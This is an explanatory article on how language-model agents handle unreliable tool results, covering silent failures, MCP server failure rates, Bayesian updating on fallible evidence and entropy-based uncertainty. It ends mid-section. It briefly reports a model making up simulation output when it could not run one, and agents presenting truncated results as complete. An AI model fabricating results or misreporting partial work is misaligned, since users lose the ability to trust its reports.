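# Unreliable tool results and environment feedback in language-model agents

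## What agents learn from tools and how it goes wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Most actions are calls to tools such as a search engine, a company's database, a Python interpreter or a web browser. What comes back after an action is called a tool result, or observation, and may be a number, a page of text, the output of a program or an error message. The agent needs these results because a model on its own has only what it learned in training, which doesn't include current information such as this morning's stock count.

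Tool results can be wrong, missing or out of date, and an agent that acts on a bad one acts badly even if the model reasons correctly. The subject here is wrong data. Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will obey them. A stock count that is off by two hundred contains no instructions and does harm only because the agent treats it as accurate.

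### The agent loop

For example, an agent that keeps a shop supplied might be told to reorder any item once the warehouse holds fewer than 20 units. One pass through the loop runs as follows.

1. The model writes a call, `stock_level(item="kettle")`.
2. The software around the model sends the call to the inventory system.
3. The result, `{"units": 12}`, enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes anything further.
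4. The model writes its next call, `place_order(item="kettle", quantity=50)`, and the loop starts again with the order confirmation as the new result.

A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as $\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the result that follows. Each action depends on the whole history before it, so a wrong figure in $o_1$, which stays in the context, can mislead the agent again at step 9, when it draws up the monthly stock report.

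### Where error enters

If the agent orders 50 kettles that the shop does not need, the model may have made the mistake, either by asking about the wrong item or by misreading the reply. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, takes seven recurring errors of this sort from an earlier taxonomy called ToolScan: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, needless repeated calls, invented function names and badly formatted output. A parallel taxonomy in the same review adds misreading a tool's output.

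But the model may have called the right function for the right item, and correctly read the reply and applied the threshold. The inventory system may have dropped a digit when reporting the warehouse's 212 kettles.

Researchers usually estimate a language model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or from how far several sampled answers agree. These methods miss the dropped digit. Suppose the warehouse holds 12 kettles on Monday and 212 on Tuesday, and the tool returns 12 on both days. The text in the model's context is the same each day, so the model's probabilities are the same too, as is any measure calculated from them. According to *Tools in the Loop* (2025), existing measures of trust in a model's output do not carry over to systems that call tools because they leave out the trustworthiness of the tool. Estimating uncertainty in content from outside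 sources, each with its own distribution of errors, is still an open problem and is one of four challenges for the field listed in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026).

The argument strictly holds only for errors that can't be detected from the text. If the tool had returned −412 units, or 12 million, the model would have had reason to doubt the result, because its training data gives it a rough idea of how many kettles a shop keeps.

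That rough idea is a prior, the probability the model gives a claim before it sees the tool result. How much a result should move the prior depends on tool reliability, which is the probability that a result is correct for the kind of call being made. The definition specifies the kind of call because a single figure for the whole tool would hide differences between calls. For example, an inventory system might be right 99 times in 100 about goods that sell slowly, but much less often about an item that sold out ten minutes ago.

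An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, an agent that claims 90% confidence in each of a hundred stock counts is calibrated if 90 of them are right. In Lin and colleagues' notation, with $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y=1$ for a correct answer, the condition is $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that the agent states. Calibration doesn't require the agent to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so an agent that says 90% every time can be calibrated without helping the shop find the ten wrong counts. For an agent with tools, calibration also depends on things outside the model. If the inventory system's accuracy drops from 90% to 70% overnight, an agent that relies on it and still states 90% confidence becomes overconfident, even though the model hasn't changed.

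### Three conditions for a correct result

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, set out what has to hold for a tool's output to be accurate. The input to the tool must be accurate, the context must be correct and sufficient, and the tool itself must work correctly. They write $i$, $c$, $t$ and $o$ for input, context, tool and output, mark the ideal version of each with a star, and let $d$ measure the distance between actual and ideal:

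$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o,o^*)<\epsilon$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. An error in the output counts only if it makes the task go worse, regardless of its size. Reading 5 kettles instead of 12 does no harm because the shop reorders either way, but reading 19 instead of 21 triggers an unnecessary order.

The input condition fails when the agent asks for "kettle" and the catalogue has two, one discontinued. A malformed input, such as a misspelt parameter, usually produces an error message, but a well-formed input with the wrong content usually produces a wrong answer without an error, and later steps then rely on that answer.

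A context failure occurs when the tool works and the call is correct, but the tool lacks information it needs. For example, a forecasting tool will suggest ordering too few kettles if it has no data on a promotion that starts on Friday. Sun and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to plan before it has opened the cupboards. Such failures are often unavoidable early in a task, because the agent has to act to find out what is in the cupboards.

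The tool itself can fail, as with the dropped digit. Sun and colleagues give another example, in which a robot's object detector labels a tomato as an apple. The detector passes the label on with no error signal, and the next component plans a route to the wrong object. Such faults matter more as developers use trained models as tools, because trained models are inherently imperfect. Sun and colleagues also tested whether language models notice a deliberately broken calculator.

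The paper makes a small error when it describes the output as accurate "if and only if" all three conditions hold. Its formula correctly states only that the conditions are sufficient for an accurate output. An inventory system frozen at 12 is still correct whenever there happen to be 12 kettles, so one correct result is weak evidence that a tool works.

### Explicit and silent, transient and permanent

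An explicit failure produces a visible sign of trouble, such as the stock call timing out or returning an error code. In a silent failure, the call returns wrong content in the expected format. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of silent tool errors for shopping agents, defines them the same way, as wrong outputs that fit the schema (the declared layout of fields and types) and raise no exception.

Other papers define silent failures slightly differently. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) count a failure as silent if the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and nobody tells the user or the agent about the gap. By this definition, a result can be entirely accurate and still be a failure, as when a service that holds 10,000 records returns the first 1,000 and the agent reports them as "the records". *Fabrication After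 Tool Failure* (2026) considers only the status that comes with the reply, so a success status with a blank, garbled or cut-off body counts as unsignalled, even though anyone who looks at the body can see that something is missing. Silent failures therefore range from an empty field, which is easy to notice, to 12 in place of 212, which nobody could notice from that result alone.

Failures also differ in how long they last. A transient failure goes away when the agent repeats the call, but a permanent one persists, so the agent has to find another route or stop and report it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that combines this distinction with the previous one. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations for the shop, and the negative stock count comes from the paper.

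| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The inventory service is restarting and returns "503 Service Unavailable". A minute later it answers. | The supplier has withdrawn this version of its ordering service, and every call returns "410 Gone". |
| Silent | The stock count reads −3, because the system has recorded today's sales before yesterday's delivery. Later it is right. | The tool counts one of the shop's two warehouses, and does so on every call. |

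When a tool fails explicitly, the agent knows that it has no answer, but it cannot always tell whether the fault is temporary or permanent. The first 503 error looks the same whether the service is restarting or has shut down permanently. When a tool fails silently, repeating the call helps only if the agent already suspects a problem, and if the fault is permanent, the retry returns the same wrong result. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested recovered far less often from silent failures than from explicit ones.

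The people who build these systems also miss silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, though they kept 87% from recurring. The best way to detect failures was to have a person read the system's output. The longest-lived failures occurred in the connections between simple parts that each worked correctly. A digit dropped between a sound database and a sound model is a failure of this kind. The paper covers a single system, so its percentages may not apply to others.

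### What goes wrong in each kind of tool

For *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues went through large logs of real exchanges between users and agents, and sorted the tool trouble they found into five categories. They kept kinds of trouble that were both common and costly. With examples from the shop, the categories are:

- execution failures, where the tool gives no valid response at all (the inventory service is down)
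- incomplete responses, with data missing or cut off (the list of suppliers stops at the letter M)
- erroneous outputs, which contain incorrect or inconsistent facts (12 for 212)
- misleading signals, unreliable content that can send the agent's reasoning the wrong way (a forum post claims that the kettle's maker has gone bankrupt)
- redundant information, a mass of irrelevant material (four hundred customer reviews around the one line that gives the price)

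Only execution failures reliably produce a visible sign that something went wrong. Redundant information, for example, can be entirely true and still make the agent's task harder, because the agent has to find the useful line in a longer context.

A search can fail because the agent sends an ambiguous query, or because the engine has an incomplete index or matches the wrong sense of a word, so that a search for kettle suppliers returns makers of kettledrums. An empty list of results can mean either that the thing does not exist or that the index lacks it. Searches can also fail with explicit errors. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, logged search requests that the service rejected and others that failed because a piece of text exceeded the length limit.

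APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another, typically fail by omitting information. Singh and colleagues audited 15 scientific databases that agents reach through a common platform. A language model compared each database's documentation, website and interfaces to find places where information might get lost. The team then ran test queries aimed at each suspected gap, and two authors checked the outcomes by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, including 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that presents an API to the agent. The most common problems were missing data or fields (38 cases) and faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). For example, a database of metabolic models returned an empty "organism" field for a model whose organism appears in the database's web search results. An agent could easily take the empty field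 to mean that the organism is unknown.

Unlike the other tools, code interpreters are rarely at fault themselves. Sun and colleagues' catalogue of real tool errors lists faults of the tool itself as "NA" for calculators and code interpreters. This slightly understates the problem, since interpreters run out of memory and the software around them often cuts long output short, but most errors come from the code. A syntax error stops the program with a message, as does a call to a function that a newer version of a library has removed, or a file that is not where the code expects it. The dangerous case is code that runs without an error message but calculates the wrong thing. For example, if a script that averages daily kettle sales reads blank days as zero, it will print a figure that is too low, and the agent will form a false belief even though the interpreter reported the program's output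 correctly.

Web pages are the least orderly source. *MCPToolBench++* logged explicit failures in which browsers would not start because a program file was missing, or browsing sessions no longer existed when the agent returned to them. Failures are silent when a page loads successfully without the content the agent came for. The server may report success but deliver a cookie notice, a login form or a CAPTCHA, or a script may fill in the price after the agent has captured the text. A page can also give a stale result, one that was once correct but no longer is, such as a price list from last spring. Often nothing on the page shows that it is out of date.

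### How often real services fail

Most measured rates come from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer outside tools to language-model applications. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as an open standard that lets applications find and call these tools. A public registry lists the servers.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 listed ones that run on the user's own machine, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening handshake, in which the client and server agree on how to communicate. Another 150 (37.5%) failed it, 53 (13.3%) required credentials, and two were no longer available as packages. In the same test on 24 well-known servers picked by hand, 16 (66.7%) started.

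Afsar tried to start each server only once, so temporary faults counted the same as permanent ones, and the share of servers that can start is probably higher than 48.8%. The sample also leaves out remotely hosted servers, which made up about half of the registry by August 2026. More importantly, in daily use somebody normally checks that a server starts before connecting an agent to it, so the 37.5% describes what people publish and is a poor guide to how often a call will fail in the middle of a task.

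Afsar found that the working servers offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal error in its schema. A format check would therefore have flagged none of them, regardless of the quality of their answers. But 1,626 of the tools (58.8%) lacked the optional annotations that tell an agent such things as whether a call only reads data or whether repeating an identical call has any further effect. This matters for transient failures. If `place_order` times out, the agent does not know whether the order went through, and without the annotation it cannot tell whether retrying is harmless or will order another 50 kettles for the shop.

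Servers also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey, scanned the internet for live MCP servers in July 2026 and confirmed 464, but 193 of them (41.6%) were absent from a second scan three days later. The second scan may have missed some that were still running, but an agent that relies on a given address should expect some servers to disappear. As for causes, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) finds that about 88% of faults fall into three categories related to configuration and settings, often mismatches between what a server does and the assumptions built into the program calling it. In the paper's survey of practitioners, the reported prevalence of faults in calling or executing tools was 53%.

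There is less evidence for search, web pages and code execution, and it consists mostly of logged causes like those above. Nearly all the rates cover explicit failures, because a program can count error codes automatically, while counting silent failures requires knowing the right answer from another source. Singh and colleagues did this by hand in their audit and found 91 failures in 198 cases. This is not a rate for ordinary use, because they tested only where they already suspected a fault.

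## How far a fallible result should change a belief

Suppose the shop's agent must find out which of two suppliers, A or B, still sells a certain kettle. From its training, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. It then looks the kettle up in a supplier database, which returns B. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the database's reliability to give the probability the agent should now assign to B.

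### One result and two candidate answers

In its odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{tool reports } B)}{P(A \mid \text{tool reports } B)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(\text{tool reports } B \mid B)}{P(\text{tool reports } B \mid A)}$$

The posterior odds, meaning the odds on B against A after the result, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if B is the right answer divided by its probability if A is.

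If the database is right 95% of the time, it returns B with probability 0.95 when B is right and 0.05 when A is right, so the likelihood ratio is 19. The prior odds on B are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying gives odds of about 8.1, which is a probability of 0.89. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Model's probability for A | Tool reliability | Likelihood ratio | Probability of B after the tool reports B |
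|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 19 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 19 | 0.02 |

If a model favors A and a tool reports B, the only alternative, B becomes more likely than A exactly when the tool's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in A. For example, if the model is 70% confident in A and the tool is right 60% of the time, A remains more likely, but the model's confidence in it should fall to 61%.

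Over-trust and over-discounting depart from this rule in opposite directions. An agent that switches to B because the 60% database reports B over-trusts the database, and will pick the wrong supplier 61% of the time. An agent that stays at 0.7 for A after the 95% database reports B over-discounts the report. The error doesn't always show in the agent's choice. An agent that ends up 99% sure of B in the first row has picked the better supplier but still over-trusted the tool. An agent that keeps A in the last row is following the rule, though it may look stubborn.

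### Many ways to be wrong

A stock count can be wrong in many more ways than a choice between two suppliers, which has only one wrong answer. If a tool has reliability $r$ and its errors are spread evenly over $k$ wrong values, it returns any particular wrong value with probability $(1-r)/k$, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the reported value is $rk/(1-r)$.

For example, suppose the true count could be anything from 0 to 100, with each value equally likely as far as the agent knows. A tool that is right 60% of the time reports 57. The likelihood ratio is now 150 instead of 1.5, and the probability of 57 rises from about 1% to 60%. A mediocre tool can be strong evidence for a specific value because it would rarely report that value by mistake.

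Real errors are not spread evenly. Suppose an inventory tool that is right 95% of the time reports 12, and the agent is considering whether the true count is 212. If the tool's errors were spread evenly over a thousand wrong values, the likelihood ratio favouring 12 over 212 would be 19,000. But if half of its errors drop the first digit, it returns 12 with probability 0.025 when the truth is 212, and the ratio is only 38. A tool frozen at 12 returns 12 whatever the truth is, so its ratio is 1 and the agent should not change its belief at all. A single reliability figure is therefore not always enough, and the agent may need to know how the tool tends to fail.

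A surprising result makes two explanations more likely at once: the world is unusual, or the tool is broken. Suppose the inventory tool works 98% of the time, and otherwise returns a random number from 0 to 999. It reports 900 kettles in a small shop, where the agent's prior for exactly 900 was one in 100,000. The two routes to this report are:

- The tool works and there really are 900 kettles: 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0000098.
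- The tool is broken and happened to return 900: 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002.

Dividing each by their sum gives a 67% probability that the tool is broken, up from 2%, and a 33% probability that there are 900 kettles, up from almost nothing. If the tool had returned an ordinary count, such as 12 with a prior of 3%, the probability that it was broken would instead have dropped below 0.1%.

*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) models a learner who is working out a hidden rule and must decide whether a failure counts against its hypothesis or has an outside cause. A "subjective reliability" parameter lets the learner blame a stiff lock, for example, without immediately dropping the hypothesis that the key opens it. Agents face the same choice when a script fails and either the code or the library could be at fault. Under Bayes' rule, however, an agent that decides the inventory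 tool is probably broken because it reported 900 must also discount the tool's next report, even if that report is exactly what the agent expected.

### Learning reliability from a track record

Tools seldom come with a reliability figure, so the agent has to estimate one from past results. A standard method uses a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate with two counts. Beta(9,1) behaves like a record of nine correct results and one wrong one, and its mean, 9/10, is the estimated reliability. Each correct result adds one to the first count, and each wrong result adds one to the second. After two more correct results and three more wrong ones, the distribution is Beta(11,4) and the estimate is 11/15, or about 0.73.

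If the supplier database had this record, its report of B would have brought the probability of B to 0.79 before the five new results and only 0.54 after them.

Beta(90,10) also has a mean of 0.90, but the same five results would lower it only to about 0.88, because it is already based on a hundred observations. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that estimate is worth. An agent that stores "this tool is 90% reliable" without the counts has lost the weight, so it cannot tell how far the tool's next mistake should change the estimate.

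The agent can score a stock count as right or wrong only if someone later counts the boxes. If it asks for a recount only when a figure looks odd, its record will contain too many obvious errors and no plausible ones. A tool can also get worse over time, which makes an old record misleading. One simple remedy is to shrink the old counts of right and wrong results before adding new ones. Halving Beta(9,1) before adding the five results gives an estimate of 0.65 instead of 0.73, but it also makes the estimate react more to bad luck.

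Agents do not reliably notice such changes unprompted. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a game where they collected keys on a grid and left through a door. Up to 20% of observed cells could be misreported, and conditions changed during play. Some agents committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules and didn't adjust when conditions changed. The best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. The game's other difficulties, including hazards and limited energy, also affected these rates, so they don't measure how well the agents tracked reliability.

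### When the inputs are wrong

Bayes' rule is a theorem, but its answer is only as good as the prior and the reliability that go into it.

Using a tool's overall reliability for every kind of call can reverse the answer. Suppose the supplier database is right 99% of the time on nine lookups in ten, and 60% of the time on the tenth kind, recently discontinued goods. Its overall reliability is 95%. An agent that applies the overall figure to a discontinued kettle will give B 0.89 when the correct figure is 0.39. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a reliability memory for agent consultation, instead makes a separate estimate for each case, using a regression on past answers that have been verified. Its estimate is

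$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted correctness score, $v$ is the uncertainty in that prediction and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no relevant history, $\mu$ is 0 and the estimate is one half. A score of 1 gives 0.84 when $v$ is 0, but only 0.69 when $v$ is 3, so thin evidence pulls the estimate back towards one half. In the two-supplier case, a reliability of one half means that the result has no effect.

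Bayesian updating may not help at all without a real reliability signal. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests an agent memory that uses Bayesian updating to weigh conflicting claims. When every source had the same reliability figure, the memory scored 67.1, below the 73.5 for keeping the latest claim. When the figures matched each source's actual reliability, it scored 100, against 74.3 for the latest claim and 48.2 for the most frequent one. Real sources don't come with such figures. The paper also tests extracting reliability from how confidently each claim was worded. As expected, this failed when the true claims were hedged and the false ones were worded confidently.

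The prior may be wrong too. In the last row of the table, the model was 99.9% sure of A, and a report of B from a 95% accurate tool hardly changed its belief. But if the model is right only 90% of the time when it claims to be 99.9% sure, its prior for A should be 0.9, and the same report raises the probability of B to 0.68. The agent should then switch to B. With the overconfident prior, it would discount the report too much while appearing to follow the rule exactly.

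Language models are often overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that the probabilities a model assigns to its output words follow the evidence and the correctness of an answer, while the confidence it states in words more closely reflects its readiness to commit. *Position* (2026) argues for Bayesian coordination of agents and recommends treating a model's stated probability as one more noisy observation and calibrating it against outcomes before use.

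A model may not have a single prior to measure. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers could belong to one probability distribution. A model that gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, when exactly one of them must happen, fails this check because the probabilities should add up to 1. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios failed for almost every combination of model and probability law. When they asked within one chat, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that asks for its prior in one call and its posterior in another may therefore be comparing numbers that don't fit one probability distribution.

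### Whether language models update this way

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, came close to testing the two-supplier case. They asked a model which of two latitudes was a city's, and measured its confidence from its output probabilities. They then told it which option another model had chosen and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, and they compared its final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer with the same prior.

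When the model could not see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is nearly correct. The switching points show the size of the over-trust. Under Bayes' rule, the model should keep its answer whenever its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy, but in practice it needed much more confidence than that before it kept its answer even half of the time:

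| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which Bayes' rule keeps the first answer | Confidence above which Gemma 3 12B usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should have no effect on the model's answer. The model would have switched some answers even without the advice, because its answers vary between samples.

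Showing the model its first answer created the opposite bias, toward keeping that answer. The model then changed its answer after opposing advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the first answer was hidden, and its confidence in the first answer rose even when the advice was blank. An agent's earlier statements usually stay in its context, so it may be subject to both biases. However, the advice was presented as coming from another model, and a model may treat a database differently. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

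Li and colleagues also ran a related test on newer models. They told six models what a source had reported about a coin's probability of landing heads, and that 95% or 55% of the source's earlier reports had been accurate. Then they showed the models sixteen tosses. An ideal observer gives less weight to the 55% source from the start, and drops either source's claim once the tosses contradict it. Suppose a 95% source says the coin lands heads 75% of the time. If only four of the sixteen tosses land heads, the probability that the source was right falls from 95% to about 1% under Li and colleagues' formula. If twelve do, it rises to nearly 99%.

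Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source and dropped its claim, but it discounted the source too little. Its first estimate followed the unreliable source with a slope of 0.82 (ideally 0.55) and the reliable one with a slope of 0.99 (ideally 0.95). Llama-3.1-8B neither discounted the unreliable source nor dropped its claim.

The same experiments show that the wording of evidence affects how much weight models give it. Li and colleagues gave nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters a record of 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts, and used further tosses to measure how many observations the resulting belief was worth. The answer should be 64 in both cases, but it was between 20 and 53 for the written-out record and between 9 and 151 for the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The question asked also affected the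 weight, with Qwen3-32B treating a source's claim as worth 77 observations when asked how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses, but 5.5 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An agent that compresses its log of tool results into a summary may therefore change how firmly it believes them.

Reasoning helps a great deal. When three of these models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, in either form. Filbry and colleagues found a similar benefit on a harder task, identifying an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probabilities of every result, so a program could calculate the correct posterior. Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from it, and their final probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian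 agent's. The newer models came close to the correct posterior when they reasoned.

In a version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that a simulation was needed, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up the output. Given a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent. These results show that current models can do the arithmetic when someone supplies the likelihoods. An agent with a real database has to estimate the likelihoods itself, which Filbry and colleagues did not test.

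Earlier results on models that answer directly are mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five model families, larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with the theorem. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, since a model can become more coherent overall and still misjudge how much evidence it has seen. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs about evidence in a trial correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, and prompting the models to update in a Bayesian way did not eliminate the deviations.

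### Updating on real tool results

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, studied models with Python and Wikipedia tools. For each question, they compared the model's belief in the correct answer before it used a tool with an estimate of the support the tool provided. When the belief was stronger than the support, 15.2% of the updates by their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% in other cases.

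Much of this difference is expected, because a model can only lose a correct answer it already held. To account for this, the team kept the starting beliefs and shuffled the updates among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. Belief in the correct answer then fell from above 50% to below 50% in 10.2% of cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data, so the starting beliefs leave about a third of the losses unexplained.

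The tool was often not at fault. When asked how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85, the model was 99% sure of the correct option, which listed two equivalent expressions. Python confirmed that both equal 98,770, but the model then switched to an option containing only the number, and was 99% sure of that. In a manual audit of 240 wrong answers, the model had misinterpreted correct evidence in 15.0% of cases and had absorbed evidence that contradicted its answer in 34.6%.

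Zhao and colleagues also took misleading clues from such failures and presented each one under different framings, with tools switched off. On average, three models abandoned a confident correct answer 49.8% of the time when the clue was framed as tool output, and 19.1% when the prompt also limited how much authority the clue should have. Some difference between framings is legitimate, since the label "tool output" gives the model information about the clue's source. Both rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the team chose cases where the model had already gone wrong.

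Unlike Bayes' rule, their explanation places the revised belief between the model's prior and the belief suggested by the tool, measured in log-odds. Under this rule, a tool expected to give weaker support than the prior should get no weight. This protects good answers from bad revisions, but it wastes independent evidence. If a model is 99% sure of A and an independent 95% tool also reports A, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 99.95%, whereas any movement towards the tool's 95% would lower it.

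Another approach is to keep the probabilities outside the model. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that a model may act differently on two histories that justify the same belief, because their wording differs. Their program does the Bayesian updating and shows the model the resulting probabilities instead of the log of past results. It first adjusts the belief for changes since the last observation, such as kettles sold, and then for the new result. In two simulated environments this improved the agents' scores and calibration, but the program had the exact error rates of the observations, which a shop's agent would have to estimate.

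*Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit on programming tasks, where a belief calculated from several tool results was on average 6.5% better than the next-best measure of whether code was correct. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead writes an updated probability and a summary of the evidence with every tool call. The paper describes this as only resembling Bayesian updating, since nothing in the system calculates a likelihood.

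## Dividing uncertainty between the model and the tool

An agent's answer can be uncertain because the model is unsure or because the tool is unreliable. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between these causes, which matters because a second source may help when the tool is unreliable but not when the model misreads what the tool returns.

Most research stops at an earlier decision. According to a survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), most methods use uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool, and leave open how to handle errors in the tool's output. An exception is *Tools in the Loop*, in which Panagiotis Lymperopoulos and Vasanth Sarathy treat the model and its tool as one system and work out the uncertainty of the final answer. They measure it by entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ is

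$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, a fair coin toss has 1, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a prompt $x$ asks whether the shop will run out of kettles before Friday. The model writes a call $a$, which passes the stock count and recent sales to a forecasting tool. The tool returns a result $z$, either yes or no, and the model writes its answer $y$. The probability of the whole sequence is

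$$p(y,z,a\mid x)=p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

The first and last factors belong to the model, and the middle one belongs to the tool. This factorisation assumes that the call affects the answer only through the result. That excludes an agent that rereads its call, sees that it entered the wrong sales figures and discounts the forecast. A second assumption is that the tool's entropy, $H(z\mid a)$, is known.

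The joint entropy of call, result and answer is the same whichever order they are taken in. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expand it in two orders, set the expansions equal and solve for the entropy of the answer:

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)+H(a\mid x)-H(z\mid y,a)-H(a\mid x,y)$$

The three positive terms are the model's uncertainty about the answer once it has the result, the tool's uncertainty about the result, and the model's uncertainty about which call to make. The two negative terms subtract variation that doesn't affect the answer. For example, if a stock tool returns 11 or 12 at random and the agent reorders below 20, the tool contributes 1 bit of uncertainty but the decision is certain. The fourth term, the uncertainty about the result that remains once the answer is known, is also 1 bit and cancels the tool's contribution.

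The negative terms are hard to calculate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a call given the answer has $p(y\mid x)$ in its denominator, and computing that term requires summing over every call the model could have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tried fitting a neural network to samples from the system instead, but the estimates were poor when they used only a few samples.

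They consider the fourth term intractable for similar reasons, but they also drop the prompt $x$ from it, which strictly they should keep. In one of their datasets, the prompt specifies which treatment goes with which diagnosis, so "treatment 1" reveals the tool's diagnosis only if you know the prompt. With $x$ restored, the term is manageable for a yes/no tool, because computing it takes only the probability of the answer under each of the two results.

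### The Strong Tool Approximation

The formula becomes much simpler when two conditions hold:

- The answer and the result depend strongly on each other. The question is very hard without the tool's output and almost trivial with it, and the result is easy to infer from the answer. The fourth term is then close to zero.
- The prompt contains everything the model needs to write the call. Knowing the answer then hardly helps to predict the call, so the third and fifth terms nearly cancel.

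What remains is the Strong Tool Approximation:

$$H(y\mid x)\approx H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)$$

Despite its name, the approximation doesn't require a good tool. The conditions describe the task, and a bad tool can satisfy them.

Suppose the forecasting tool returns yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.469 bits. The model repeats the tool's answer 99% of the time and reverses it otherwise, which adds 0.081 bits. The approximation therefore gives a total of 0.550 bits.

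The exact value is easy to compute here because there is only one possible call. The agent answers yes with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so the entropy of its answer is 0.494 bits. The approximation is 0.056 bits higher because it drops the term $H(z\mid y,a)$. This term isn't zero because in about one in twelve cases where the agent answers no, the tool returned yes, so the answer doesn't fully reveal the tool's result.

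In that example the approximation is slightly too high, but it can be far too low if the call is ambiguous. Suppose the shop sells a steel kettle and a glass one, and the model is equally likely to look up either. The database always returns 12 for steel and 40 for glass, and the model copies the figure. Both terms of the approximation are then zero, although the answer is equally likely to be 12 or 40 and so has an entropy of 1 bit. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the approximation to become less accurate when the model must choose among several tools, because the right call is then harder to determine from the prompt. They also expect it to become less accurate over several rounds of calls, as early errors accumulate.

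### Counting meanings instead of wordings

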